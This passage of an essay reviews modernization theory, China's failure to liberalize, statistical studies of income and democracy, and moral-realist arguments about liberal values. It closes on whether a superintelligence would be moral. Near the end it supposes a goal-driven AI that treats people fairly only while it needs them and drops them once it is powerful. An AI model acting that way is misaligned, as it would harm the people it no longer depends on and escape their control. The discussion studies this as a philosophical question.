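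Johnston replies that such critics misdescribed the policy. He argues that officials expected Chinese society to become more liberal but thought that political reform would depend on the Party and on outside pressure. In 1997, Clinton also hoped to draw China into international arrangements on security, trade, arms control, terrorism and crime, the environment and human rights. Johnston sees progress in all of these areas except human rights. Thomas (2019), in *Matters of Record*, adds that Clinton's seven national security strategies included the goal of progress on human rights in China but never mentioned making the country a democracy.

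Many of the speeches support Johnston. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, told senators in 1997 that political progress in China was "by no means inevitable". Clinton said in 1998 that he did not believe trade alone would inevitably bring freedom. A week before his March 2000 speech, he told employees of an internet company that of course nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years, according to *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000).

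Other statements are harder to reconcile with Johnston's account. In early 1997, Clinton predicted that the "spirit of liberty" would grow in China, compared this to the fall of the Berlin Wall, and said, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston reads the remark mainly as a forecast of pressure on the government. But the fall of the Berlin Wall was part of the collapse of a communist government, so the comparison suggests more than pressure. In the March 2000 speech, Clinton said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". George H. W. Bush wrote in 1998 that commercial incentives make the move to democracy "inexorable". George W. Bush was more careful in 1999, saying there were "no guarantees" but "time is on our side".

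Thomas suggests that Clinton may have made the March speech more emotive than his earlier ones to persuade a sceptical Congress. If so, the public heard the boldest version of the forecast while Congress was deciding what to do.

The speeches show that Johnston is right about the policy's other aims, and that officials usually stopped short of promising democracy. But officials also said they expected China to become politically freer, so Campbell and Ratner are right that an important expectation failed. Johnston accepts that engagement failed on political and civil rights by Clinton's own standard, but replies that officials never gave those rights much priority. That may be a fair defense of the policy, but the forecast was still wrong, whatever else officials wanted from trade.

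Clinton's most careful claim was that WTO membership would move China "faster and further in the right direction" than rejection would. China has not moved in that direction politically, as its falling Freedom House score shows. It is much harder to judge whether China would be even less free without the trade deal. Johnston thinks a China cut off from world markets might have been more hostile and more heavily armed, with the same party still in charge.

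## Statistical tests of whether rising income brings democracy

China is only one country. To judge modernization theory itself, we need to compare many countries over many years.

The correlation between income and democracy that Lipset reported in 1959 has held up, but researchers disagree about why it exists. Using only income per person, Przeworski and Limongi correctly identified whether a country was a democracy in a given year in 77 percent of cases between 1950 and 1990. In *Democracy, Development and the International System* (2011), the political scientist Carles Boix got 76 percent for the years after the Second World War and 91 percent for the years before the First.

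### How survival alone can produce the correlation

Przeworski and Limongi identified 224 regimes (101 democracies and 123 dictatorships) in their 135 countries. They left out six countries that got at least half their revenue from oil. They counted a country as a democracy if elections filled both the legislature and the chief executive's office and the opposition had some chance of winning. They then calculated how often each kind of regime replaced the other at different income levels, measured in 1985 international dollars.

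| Income per person | Dictatorships becoming democracies, per year | Democracies breaking down, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

The last column shows the clearest pattern. A democracy with an income below $1,000 could expect to last about eight years. No democracy fell at an income above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level, including 252 years of economic crisis, and all of them survived. One possible reason, suggested by Lipset, is that wealth lowers the stakes of politics. Another is that the damage from a civil conflict takes longer to repair in a rich country.

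This pattern could explain the whole correlation. Suppose that dictatorships become democratic at a rate of 2 percent a year at every income, so that wealth does nothing to bring them down. Democracies break down at 8 percent a year in poor countries and 0.2 percent a year in rich ones. In the long run, the share of democracies settles at the level where as many countries become democracies each year as stop being democracies:

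share of democracies = transition rate ÷ (transition rate + breakdown rate)

Suppose that each year 2 percent of dictatorships become democracies, whatever their income, while 8 percent of poor democracies and 0.2 percent of rich ones become dictatorships. In the long run, the share of democracies would be 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20 percent, among poor countries and 2 ÷ (2 + 0.2), or 91 percent, among rich ones. Income and democracy would be strongly correlated even though wealth never causes a transition to democracy. The correlation would take a long time to appear, since if all the rich countries started as dictatorships, only about 44 percent would be democracies after 30 years.

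A dictatorship's chance of liberalizing would still be 2 percent a year as it grew richer, although someone who saw the 20 and 91 percent might expect it to liberalize. Similarly, if developers test their most capable AI models hardest and release only those that behave well, capability and good behavior will be correlated among released models, even if capability has no effect on values.

### Whether rich dictatorships fall more often

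Przeworski and Limongi concluded that development does not breed democracies, but their own figures are less clear. The rate at which dictatorships became democracies was almost ten times as high in the $5,001–6,000 income group as in the poorest group. The rate was lower above $7,000, but that figure comes from a single transition in 30 years of dictatorship.

They argued that the rise hardly mattered. Above $5,000, dictatorships fell at 5.7 percent a year and democracies at about 0.2 percent, which gives a long-run share of 96.1 percent democracies. Faster transitions could add less than four percentage points to that share. But slower transitions are the more relevant comparison. If rich dictatorships fell as rarely as the poorest ones, the long-run share would be only about 74 percent.

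A more serious problem for modernization theory was that higher income made dictatorships less likely to become democracies in newer states, the countries to which the theory had mainly offered hope. In countries that already existed in 1950, an extra $1,000 in income per person raised a dictatorship's yearly chance of becoming a democracy by 1.12 percentage points. In countries that became independent later, the same increase lowered the chance by 1.90 points.

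In *Endogenous Democratization* (2003), Boix and Stokes defended the theory. They pointed out that if development turns dictatorships into democracies at incomes of $2,000 or $3,000, few dictatorships will be left to observe at $7,000. Suppose that by 2050 only one remained, in a country with an income of $10,000. The transition rate at that income would be either 100 percent or zero, depending on whether that one dictatorship fell.

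Boix and Stokes also objected to starting the data in 1950. Of the 20 countries that entered the data with incomes above $4,000, 17 were already democracies, so the sample left out their transitions to democracy. When Boix and Stokes extended the data back to 1850, they found a large effect of income in the early years. Before 1925, the estimated chance of a transition rose from less than 5 percent a year at an income of $1,000 to more than 20 percent at $3,500.

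After 1945, the effect was much weaker. The same model implies that a country's chance of becoming democratic rose from about 2 percent a year at $1,000 to 3 percent at $7,000, a difference too small to distinguish statistically from zero. One reason may be that the Soviet Union kept fairly rich countries in Eastern Europe from democratizing. In a fuller model of the postwar years, leaving out the countries under Soviet control roughly doubled the estimated effect of income. Still, forecasts about China depended on wealth having a strong effect in the modern world, and the best evidence for such an effect came from before 1925.

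The results also depend on how researchers classify regimes. In *Democratic Transitions*, Epstein and colleagues (2006) used three categories, including partial democracy, and concluded that modernization theory "stands up well".

### Comparing each country with its own past

The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but both differences might go back to their colonial histories. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, therefore asked whether Colombia becomes more democratic when Colombia itself gets richer. They used data on 150 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000 and estimated this equation:

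d(i,t) = α·d(i,t−1) + γ·y(i,t−1) + x(i,t−1)′β + μ(t) + δ(i) + u(i,t)

Here d(i,t) is the democracy score of country i in period t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and y(i,t−1) is the logarithm of its income per person one period earlier. The coefficient α allows for democracy's tendency to persist. The x term covers any other factors the researchers include, μ(t) covers changes that affect all countries at once, and u(i,t) is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient γ, the effect of income, is the one that matters for modernization theory.

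The country fixed effect, δ(i), gives each country its own baseline. It absorbs everything about a country that stays the same throughout the period, such as its geography or colonial past. Lasting differences between the United States and Colombia therefore no longer influence γ, which depends only on how each country changes over time.

Without fixed effects, γ was 0.072, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.010. Adding fixed effects reduced it to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035, and the relationship between income and democracy disappeared. Acemoglu and colleagues also found no positive effect with a different measure of democracy, over intervals of ten and twenty years, or over the whole twentieth century in a smaller group of countries. They then used past savings rates and the incomes of trading partners to isolate changes in income that politics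 was unlikely to have caused, and again found no effect.

The main estimate of 0.010 does not rule out the original 0.072, because a range of two standard errors on either side runs from −0.06 to 0.08. Other estimates in the paper are harder to reconcile with a positive effect. One method designed for this kind of data gave −0.129, with the upper end of the range at about 0.02.

The original estimate of 0.072 also implies a large effect for countries that have multiplied their incomes several times. Acemoglu and colleagues call it small because a 10 percent rise in income would raise the democracy score by only about 0.024, even in the long run. But if 0.072 were the true effect, an eightfold rise would eventually add about 0.5, the entire gap between Colombia and the United States. Whether the effect is real therefore matters a great deal for a country like China.

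Later researchers have disagreed about the method. The abstract of *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method "must produce insignificant income effects" and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed effects remove much of the variation in income and may make measurement errors worse. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* reports significant effects that differ between former colonies and other countries. *Panel data models with randomly generated groups* (2025) gives a long-run effect of about 0.2 to 0.3, which it describes as very small, though this is close to the 0.245 that Acemoglu and colleagues found before adding fixed effects.

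Acemoglu and colleagues explain the correlation by events centuries ago, such as European colonization, that set some countries on a path to both prosperity and democracy and others on a path to neither. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, they apply the same explanation to the survival of democracies and find no evidence that income protects a democracy either. If this is right, little remains of even the weaker claim, which Przeworski and Limongi accepted, that income helps democracies survive.

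Democracy might also raise income. A well-known estimate is that it raises output per person by about 21 percent in the long run, but *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) finds only 4 to 6 percent using the same data and other methods. Both effects are far too small to explain why rich countries are many times richer than poor ones, so democracy's effect on income can account for only a small part of the correlation between the two.

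### What happens after a dictator leaves

Under Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain from 1939 until he died in 1975, income per person quadrupled, but the government remained a dictatorship. Within a few years of his death, Spain was one of the world's most democratic countries. Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, argues that, as in Spain, development builds pressure for democracy that tends to have an effect only once the ruler has gone.

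Treisman started from the same equation as Acemoglu and colleagues and also found no effect for 1960–2000. He then used data from 1820 to 2008 and kept only countries that were not yet democracies. A country with a perfect democracy score cannot become more democratic as it gets richer, so including such countries makes the effect look smaller. Income still made no clear difference over one or five years, but it did over ten to twenty. In the ten-year data, the long-run effect of income was 0.17 if a leader had recently left and 0.05 if not.

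Treisman also listed the 21 dictators between 1875 and 2004 under whom income passed $6,000 in 1990 dollars. In 16 cases, the country became more democratic in the decade after the ruler left. Across all 21, democracy scores rose by an average of 8.1 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 for undemocratic countries in general. The 16 cases are not separate confirmations, however, because four of the rulers led the Soviet Union or its allies, which changed as part of a single collapse, and West Germany became democratic after military defeat and occupation.

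Dictators who stay in power for decades are rarely reformers, because rulers who are open to reform tend either to democratize or to lose power early. Fast growth also helps a ruler stay in office, so a dictatorship with a booming economy can look secure while its society is becoming harder to rule. Indonesia's income tripled under Suharto, and his position looked solid in 1996. Two years later, street protests forced him out and the country became a democracy.

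Treisman (2020), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, calls this view "conditional modernization theory". It holds that only dictatorship is stable in very poor countries and only democracy in very rich ones. In between, either can last, and the outcome depends on whether enough people act together when something disrupts the old order, such as a leader's death, a lost war or an economic crisis. This would explain why dictatorships fall at such different income levels, and why so many fall at once.

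A dictatorship with an income of $10,000 per person is an estimated 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to adopt at least minimally competitive elections within twenty years. For liberal democracy, the difference is only 23 points, and that estimate is uncertain. People who expected wealth to liberalize China hoped for independent courts and a free press as well as elections, and the evidence that wealth brings all of these is weaker.

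### A possible reason why the studies disagree

Most of these studies assume that extra income has the same effect at every level of development. If it helps democracy at some levels and harms it at others, the average effect can be near zero. In *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026) tested for this with data on 113 countries and 23 variables. They compared an ordinary linear model with a neural network that lets the effect of each variable change size or direction. They also checked whether removing a relationship made the network's forecasts worse on data it was not trained on.

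The linear model showed no direct effect of income. In the neural network, income improved the forecasts, but the direction of its effect varied with the level of development. The network's forecasts were about 10 percent more accurate than those of the best linear model. If this result holds up, both sides were partly right, because income matters but getting richer does not always move a country toward democracy.

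Coppedge and colleagues found that the strongest direct influences on democracy were civil society, the rule of law and well-organized political parties. They caution that a variable can improve forecasts without being a cause. But their finding fits the argument of Bueno de Mesquita and Downs that rulers can allow growth while restricting whatever helps their opponents organize.

### South Korea and Taiwan

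South Korea and Taiwan, which both grew quickly under dictatorship and then democratized, are the theory's best-known successes. South Korea's income per person was $911 in 1961. In 1985 it passed $4,115, the level at which Przeworski and Limongi's model gives even odds of democracy, and the country became a democracy three years later. Taiwan passed that level in 1979 but took much longer to democratize.

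South Korea and Taiwan also fit the argument about leaders, although reform in both places began while a dictator was still in office. On the 21-point scale, South Korea rose 9 points under its last dictator, Chun Doo-hwan, and another 5 in the decade after he left. Taiwan rose 6 points under Chiang Ching-kuo and 10 afterwards. Treisman notes that the reforms came within ten years of the previous leader's departure.

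It is still hard to prove that wealth caused a dictatorship to fall. Przeworski and Limongi suppose that Taiwan's dictatorship had faced a 2 percent risk of falling each year for reasons unrelated to development. It would then have had about a 50 percent chance of falling between 1961 and 1995, even if Taiwan had stayed poor. They compare crediting development for such a fall to blaming old age when a falling brick kills a 78-year-old. They think Taiwan most likely democratized for geopolitical reasons.

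That argument is stronger against one case than against several. Przeworski and Limongi found 19 dictatorships that had grown over a long period and passed an income of $4,115. Boix and Stokes point out that two of them fell in the year they reached that income and five more, including South Korea, became democracies within four years. They count ten as true exceptions. This is a much better record than chance would suggest if dictatorships fell at 2 percent a year, but it is a poor basis for predicting what any one of them would do.

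The middle-class route also has some support. *A Political Economy Definition of the Middle Class* (2025) reports that, with income per person held constant, countries tend to be more democratic where people in the middle receive a larger share of income, and less democratic where the top 1 percent does. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that how income is distributed may matter as well as how much there is.

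### The Gulf states, Singapore and weakened democracies

The Gulf monarchies have some of the highest incomes in the world but remain authoritarian. Treisman argues that they grew rich without modernizing. Oil exports push up the exchange rate, which makes it harder for local factories to compete and leaves fewer jobs for women. Education levels are low for such rich countries, and many citizens depend on the government for work and cheap fuel. Oil reserves are also hard to move abroad. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) describes the theory that elites resist democracy more strongly when voters could tax wealth its owners cannot move.

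This defense is stronger than leaving oil states out, because researchers can measure schooling and factory work without looking at the political outcome. But it implies that income was never the real cause. If education, industry and independent livelihoods bring democracy, a forecast based on income alone will fail wherever a country gets rich without them.

Oil can't explain why Singapore became rich without democratizing, because it has none. Its income reached $11,698 in 1990, when Przeworski and Limongi's model gave it a 99 percent chance of being a democracy. According to the abstract of *Endogenous Democratization*, some countries that developed under dictatorship would be expected to democratize in as few as three years after reaching $12,000. Singapore passed that income long ago, and Treisman still calls it the one anomaly that is hard to explain.

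By his count, every country that had ever exceeded about $25,000 per person was a democracy, a repressive oil state or Singapore. China was below $15,000 in 2016, so he did not consider it unusual. Like Rowen's thresholds, this one will have to change if China passes it without liberalizing.

Some richer democracies have also weakened. Hungary's per capita income was already $5,650 in 1987, close to the level above which no democracy in Przeworski and Limongi's data had fallen. The country has since grown much richer, but Freedom House moved it from Free to Partly Free in 2019. Freedom House also lowered the United States' score from 94 out of 100 to 83 between 2010 and 2020. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, though that count includes countries at all income levels.

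The rule that rich democracies survive defines democracy narrowly, as holding contested elections. Hungary and the United States both continued to hold them, so neither breaks the rule. Wealth seems to protect competitive elections better than it protects independent courts and media.

### The version of the theory that survives

The strong version of the claim, that every dictatorship liberalizes once it is rich enough, is false. Singapore is a counterexample, and nobody has found an income at which dictatorships reliably liberalize.

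A weaker version of the claim has good support. Competitive elections are much more likely to last in rich countries than in poor ones, although Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that wealth is the reason. Development also seems to make a dictatorship more likely to become democratic over ten to twenty years, especially after a leader leaves office. The effect depends on whether growth brings education, independent work and organized groups, and on whether the government can suppress them. It may also depend on how citizens' values change.

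This version can't supply dates like Rowen's, because it makes the timing depend on events that income does not predict. It does indicate when reform is most likely, and China had that kind of opening in 2012, when it got a new leader after three decades of rapid growth. The country has become less free since then, which is discouraging, though it is only one case.

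## The argument that liberal values spread because they are true

Modernization theorists attribute the spread of liberal values to growing wealth, schooling and city life. In *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) proposes instead that these values spread because they are true and people are slowly discovering this. If he is right, human history supports part of the convergence claim, because it shows thinking beings gradually finding moral truth.

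By liberalism, Huemer means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of each individual and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. His argument has five steps:

1. Over many centuries, and faster in the last two, societies across the world have become more liberal on many separate issues.
2. A change this broad and consistent is very unlikely to be chance, so it needs an explanation.
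3. Explanations that leave out moral truth, such as those from evolution or culture, fail.
4. Moral realism succeeds. If liberal values are true and people have some ability to recognize moral truths, societies should drift toward those values.
5. Until someone finds a better explanation, the change is therefore evidence that moral realism is true and that liberal values are the correct ones.

For the first step, Huemer points to the decline of murder, war, torture, slavery, segregation and empire, along with the spread of democracy and votes for women. In a draft of his article *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he reports that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery is now illegal in every country. He cares most about the change in attitudes behind these trends. Aristotle, for example, described the capture of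 slaves as a kind of hunting or war, and in 1804 the US vice president, Aaron Burr, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks.

### Explanations from evolution and prosperity

Huemer answers philosophers who try to debunk moral beliefs by tracing them to causes unrelated to truth, such as natural selection. He argues that selection cannot explain the rise of liberalism. If liberal values had always helped people leave more descendants, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they never helped, selection cannot explain their rise. If they began to help only recently, the change came much too fast for selection to have caused it. American attitudes to segregation shifted within decades, and there is no sign that racists in the 1960s had fewer children than other people.

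The explanation closest to modernization theory is that people become liberal when they are prosperous and safe. Huemer considers a version of this in which genes produce illiberal beliefs in hard times and liberal ones in good times. He replies that aristocrats were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else. He adds that evolution could not have prepared people for life in a rich society, since almost everyone lived in a poor one until recently.

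These are good objections to the idea of a specialized gene, but prosperity could change values without one. People who no longer fear hunger or attack may have less reason to obey a chief or distrust strangers. The aristocrats are also a weaker counterexample than they seem, because their wealth depended on oppressing other people.

Huemer argues that economic explanations for the spread of liberal values cover too little. Slavery may have lost support because it suited farming better than industry, but that wouldn't explain why torture, conquest and the exclusion of women lost support in the same few centuries. It would be a remarkable coincidence if each change had a separate economic cause.

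### How reformers could move a society toward moral truth

Huemer thinks people can know some moral truths a priori, meaning without relying on observation, through the same general capacity that lets them know mathematics. Emotion, upbringing and evolved bias often mislead them. In his account, some people are slightly less biased than their neighbors and notice a mistake in the prevailing morality, though they rarely see the whole truth. For example, John Locke argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions, but not atheists. Once a society had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could go further.

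Huemer argues that reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and have more influence. He expects intelligent and reflective people to be better at recognizing widely accepted errors, and also more likely to become writers, professors or leaders.

Huemer argues that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so people were likely to recognize in time that slavery was seriously unjust. Because people also tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, abolition was predictable. On this account, the injustice itself did not physically cause abolition. One objection is that nobody could detect moral facts if they have no effects. Huemer answers that numbers have no effects either, and people still know mathematics.

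The argument relies heavily on the assumption that moral beliefs become more accurate. They have become more liberal over history, but that makes them more accurate only if liberalism is correct. Huemer also trusts liberal beliefs because they go against the biases that evolution and culture are likely to produce, such as favoring one's own group.

### Whether the changes were independent

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the changes Huemer describes did not happen separately. Their coincidence is therefore less striking. Campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped, and American movements for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights and influenced each other. Countries also influenced one another. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United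 Nations after the shared experience of a world war. The liberal countries therefore do not count as independent discoveries of liberal values, just as the countries above Rowen's income threshold were not independent cases.

Such influence explains why the changes went together, but not why they went in a liberal direction. Hopster explains the direction partly by conditions that many societies came to share, such as industry, education and frequent dealings with strangers, which favor rules that help people cooperate. He also cites people's wish to be consistent. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two practices or change their view of one. As Hopster admits, consistency does not determine which view will change, and people have sometimes become consistent by caring about fewer others.

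Hopster's account explains the timing of abolition better than Huemer's. People had argued against slavery long before the abolitionist movement grew strong. Hopster cites research by the philosopher Nigel Pleasants suggesting that the campaign succeeded only when wage labor offered a workable alternative. Huemer's possible reply that moral knowledge spreads slowly does not explain why opposition to slavery prevailed in the nineteenth century rather than the fifteenth.

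One can also reject Huemer's realism and still believe in moral progress. The book *Moral Teleology* argues that realism cannot account for moral progress and explains it instead by cultural evolution, in which societies store and pass on improvements to their rules and institutions.

### Self-interest, empathy and better policing

A more specific reason for the trend toward liberal values is that most people benefit from it. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, argues that people near the bottom of a hierarchy, who are the majority, want equal treatment because it benefits them, and demand it when they have enough power. Equality therefore does not conflict with self-interest in the way Huemer's point about bias suggests.

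Cofnas begins with nomadic hunter-gatherers. In every such society that anthropologists have observed, men refuse to take orders from other men, and the group shares the meat of large animals. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and supported larger populations, with rulers and armies that were much harder to resist. If hunter-gatherers of the distant past lived like recent ones, modern liberalism is partly a return to an earlier condition. The long rise that Huemer describes would then be the second half of a U-shaped curve, at least for how people treat members of their own group. Hunter-gatherers were often extremely violent toward outsiders.

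Self-interest also accounts for much of the decline in violence. People have always disliked living in danger, but without a government they may have to attack first or be attacked. A warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people, told an anthropologist that they were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies. Better policing can reduce killing without a change in values. The US murder rate fell by about half after the early 1990s, and Cofnas points out that nobody thinks Americans approved of murder before that. As violence becomes rarer, people become more sensitive to the violence that remains.

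Cofnas's account predicts the limits of liberalism better than Huemer's does. The French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man and then banned women's political clubs in 1793. That is easier to explain if they mainly wanted equality for themselves than if they had discovered that all people are equal. People also tend to care less about foreigners. The United States spends less than 1 percent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57 percent of likely voters said the government spent too much on it. Huemer can attribute both cases to bias that people have not yet overcome, since he expects reformers to see only part of the truth. But he says less about which biases will last.

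The growing concern for animals is harder to explain by self-interest, because animals cannot vote, strike or rebel. Cofnas explains it by empathy, which he says evolved because it was useful to help relatives and partners who would return the favor. A realist could answer that eyesight also evolved because it was useful, and it still shows us real objects. Cofnas thinks the realist has to show that empathy detects moral truth in a similar way.

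He argues that a liberal trend supports realism only if realism makes the trend more likely than its rivals do. If self-interest and empathy would have produced much the same history in a world without moral facts, we cannot use that history to judge whether moral facts exist. He does not claim to have disproved realism. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* makes a related point against the philosopher Michael Smith, who also argued that growing agreement supports realism. People can come to agree through causes unrelated to good reasoning, so a realist needs separate evidence that they agreed for the right reasons.

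### Moral truth as enlightened self-interest

A defender of moral truth could accept Cofnas's history and deny that it debunks anything. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that Cofnas defeats only Huemer's kind of realism, in which moral facts do not depend on what anyone wants. Arvan defends an alternative in which moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends in the long run. For example, slaves gain from freedom and oppressors gain from avoiding revolt, and both sides learn moral truths when they learn this from experience. This is realism in a looser sense than usual, because the truths depend on people's ends.

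Philosophers have given different reasons why self-interest should lead to liberal values. David Gauthier argued that markets create problems such as pollution, which people can solve only through joint rules, and that people will freely accept only fair rules. Arvan's own theory is that a prudent person avoids wrongdoing because nobody knows what they will later want or suffer, and because wrongdoing often ends in disaster for the wrongdoer. Arvan thinks history can test these theories, since each describes a different way that societies become liberal.

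Critics usually object that this is only prudence, and that morality sometimes requires people to act against their own interests. Arvan replies that philosophers disagree about whether morality must be independent of what people want. But he admits that some kings, tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from oppression all their lives, so it is unclear whether his theory gives them any reason to stop. This is a serious problem for any forecast based on self-interest. If surveillance technology lets a government prevent revolt easily, as it may in China, the government loses one of its main reasons to treat people better.

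### Survey evidence for a worldwide trend

Huemer and most of his critics accept that values have become more liberal around the world. For recent decades, we can check this against the World Values Survey, which has polled representative samples in many countries in seven waves since 1981.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the best-known account of values based on these surveys. According to Inglehart, economic development makes people feel secure, and they put less weight on obedience to the group and more on self-expression and personal autonomy. Welzel calls these "emancipative" values and argues that they encourage participatory democracy. This adds a step to modernization theory, since wealth changes government by first changing values. It also implies that countries' values should become more alike as poorer countries get rich.

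In *Worldwide divergence of values* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values had instead grown further apart. They analyzed how 406,185 people in 76 countries answered 40 questions that appeared in every survey wave between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they measured how much countries differed by taking the standard deviation of the countries' average answers.

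The standard deviation tended to rise for 27 of the 40 questions. The average increase was small, about 0.004 per wave on a scale from 0 to 1, but between the first and last waves the standard deviation rose by 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for whether children should learn obedience. Countries diverged most on emancipative values, which Inglehart and Welzel expected development to spread.

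Countries can diverge by moving in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent. Countries can also diverge by moving in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On the scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

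Average emancipative values rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa. Wealth still matters, since countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values. But Jackson and Medvedev found that richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe, with no clear pattern of this kind in Asia or Africa. Neighboring countries also became more alike. The standardized effect of geographic closeness on similarity in values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last.

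However, the divergence slowed in the later waves, and in 33 countries with data for each decade, values were no more distinctive in the 2010s than in the 2000s. The 40 questions also do not cover all values. People who share Huemer's broad liberalism can disagree about euthanasia or prostitution, and almost nobody defends slavery, his clearest example.

More recent evidence gives some support to the idea that societies are moving in a common direction. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, the unwritten rules for how to behave in a given situation. These norms have loosened over time but still differ between societies. They concern manners more than justice, so they are only indirect evidence about moral equality or violence.

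### What follows if liberalization is regional or reversible

The surveys weaken the first step of Huemer's argument, at least for the past forty years. He wrote in his draft that it was hard to think of any issue on which attitudes had moved in an illiberal direction, and that democracy appeared "poised to take over the globe". Attitudes to obedience in Pakistan are a counterexample to the first claim, and the second looks premature because many countries have recently become more autocratic.

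A regional trend also fits badly with Huemer's comparison between morality and science. He points out that astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela agree about the age of the Earth. If moral knowledge spread the same way, a country's neighbors should matter less over time as good arguments reached everyone. The surveys show neighbors mattering more, which suggests much of the change comes from regional influence and shared traditions.

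But Huemer never said that progress would be quick or even, and a true belief might cause divergence while it spreads. Suppose that each country either fully accepts a new value (scored 1) or fully rejects it (scored 0). When 10 percent of countries accept it, the standard deviation is 0.3. It rises to 0.5 when half accept it and falls back to 0.3 when 90 percent do. The divergence since 1981 could therefore be the first half of a process that ends in convergence. But a false belief or a fashion would produce the same curve as it spread, and a value that stopped spreading halfway would produce the same initial rise.

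Realists can also explain reversals by bias, propaganda or censorship. Chen and Yang's experiment with Chinese students gives this some support, since students who read uncensored news came to trust their government less. But if realists attribute every advance to truth and every retreat to bias, their theory will fit any history. To avoid this, they would have to identify the biases in advance and predict where liberal values will spread. The most useful cases would be ones in which the people who change their values gain nothing, and those who benefit have no power to demand the change. The growing concern for animals is the best example so far, although empathy could explain that too.

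Moral realism does not depend on Huemer's argument, because realists do not think that agreement makes a moral claim true. But a realist who gives up the argument loses one piece of evidence for realism and a reason to expect that people will reliably find moral truths.

### Whether the argument extends to other minds

Huemer bases moral knowledge on the same general capacity that people use in mathematics, rather than on a special moral sense or human emotions. If he is right, his argument would apply at least partly to nonhuman minds. Any mind with that capacity could in principle gain moral knowledge, and one with fewer evolved biases than humans might gain it faster.

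However, his evidence comes from one species whose members share a biology and much of their history. It cannot show whether a mind with no human emotions or upbringing would find the same moral claims obvious. Language models learn from human writing, so they do not provide an independent check.

The explanation of abolition also assumes that humans tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust. That is a fact about human motives, so even if the argument shows that other minds would discover moral truths, it does not show that those minds would act on them.

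The rival explanations apply less well to AI. In Cofnas's account, people became more liberal because they could be hurt, had evolved empathy and lived among others strong enough to resist them. A mind without these features would have no similar reason to change. Arvan's version applies to any agent that pursues its ends rationally, but how that agent should act depends on its ends and on how much it needs other people. Bostrom's sand-counting AI would treat people fairly as long as doing so helped it count. If it became powerful enough to do without them, it would be in the same position as Arvan's successful tyrant.

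Huemer's explanation therefore provides most of the support for the convergence claim. The other two provide very little, even though they better explain when liberal values spread and where they stop spreading.

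## Philosophical arguments that a superintelligence would be moral

Huemer's argument depends on human history. Other arguments for the convergence claim start from the nature of intelligence and conclude that any sufficiently intelligent agent would be good, whoever built it. If one of them is sound, the orthogonality thesis is false.

### Bostrom's case for orthogonality

Planning works in much the same way whatever the goal. A system that is good at predicting events and comparing ways to reach a target can use those skills to cure diseases or to count grains of sand. This is Bostrom's main reason for thinking that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's final goal.

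Bostrom also warns that people's intuitions about minds are based on a very small sample. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had very different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. Evolution gave both desires for things like food, safety and a good reputation. An AI need not care about any of these, so the values that intelligent humans share are weak evidence about what an intelligent machine would want.

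*Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis in three steps. It first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, both as idealized mathematical designs and as physical machines. It then argues that if humans can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, they can give it any of a very wide range of goals. Finally, it argues that the same holds for any superintelligence that humans could build, directly or indirectly.

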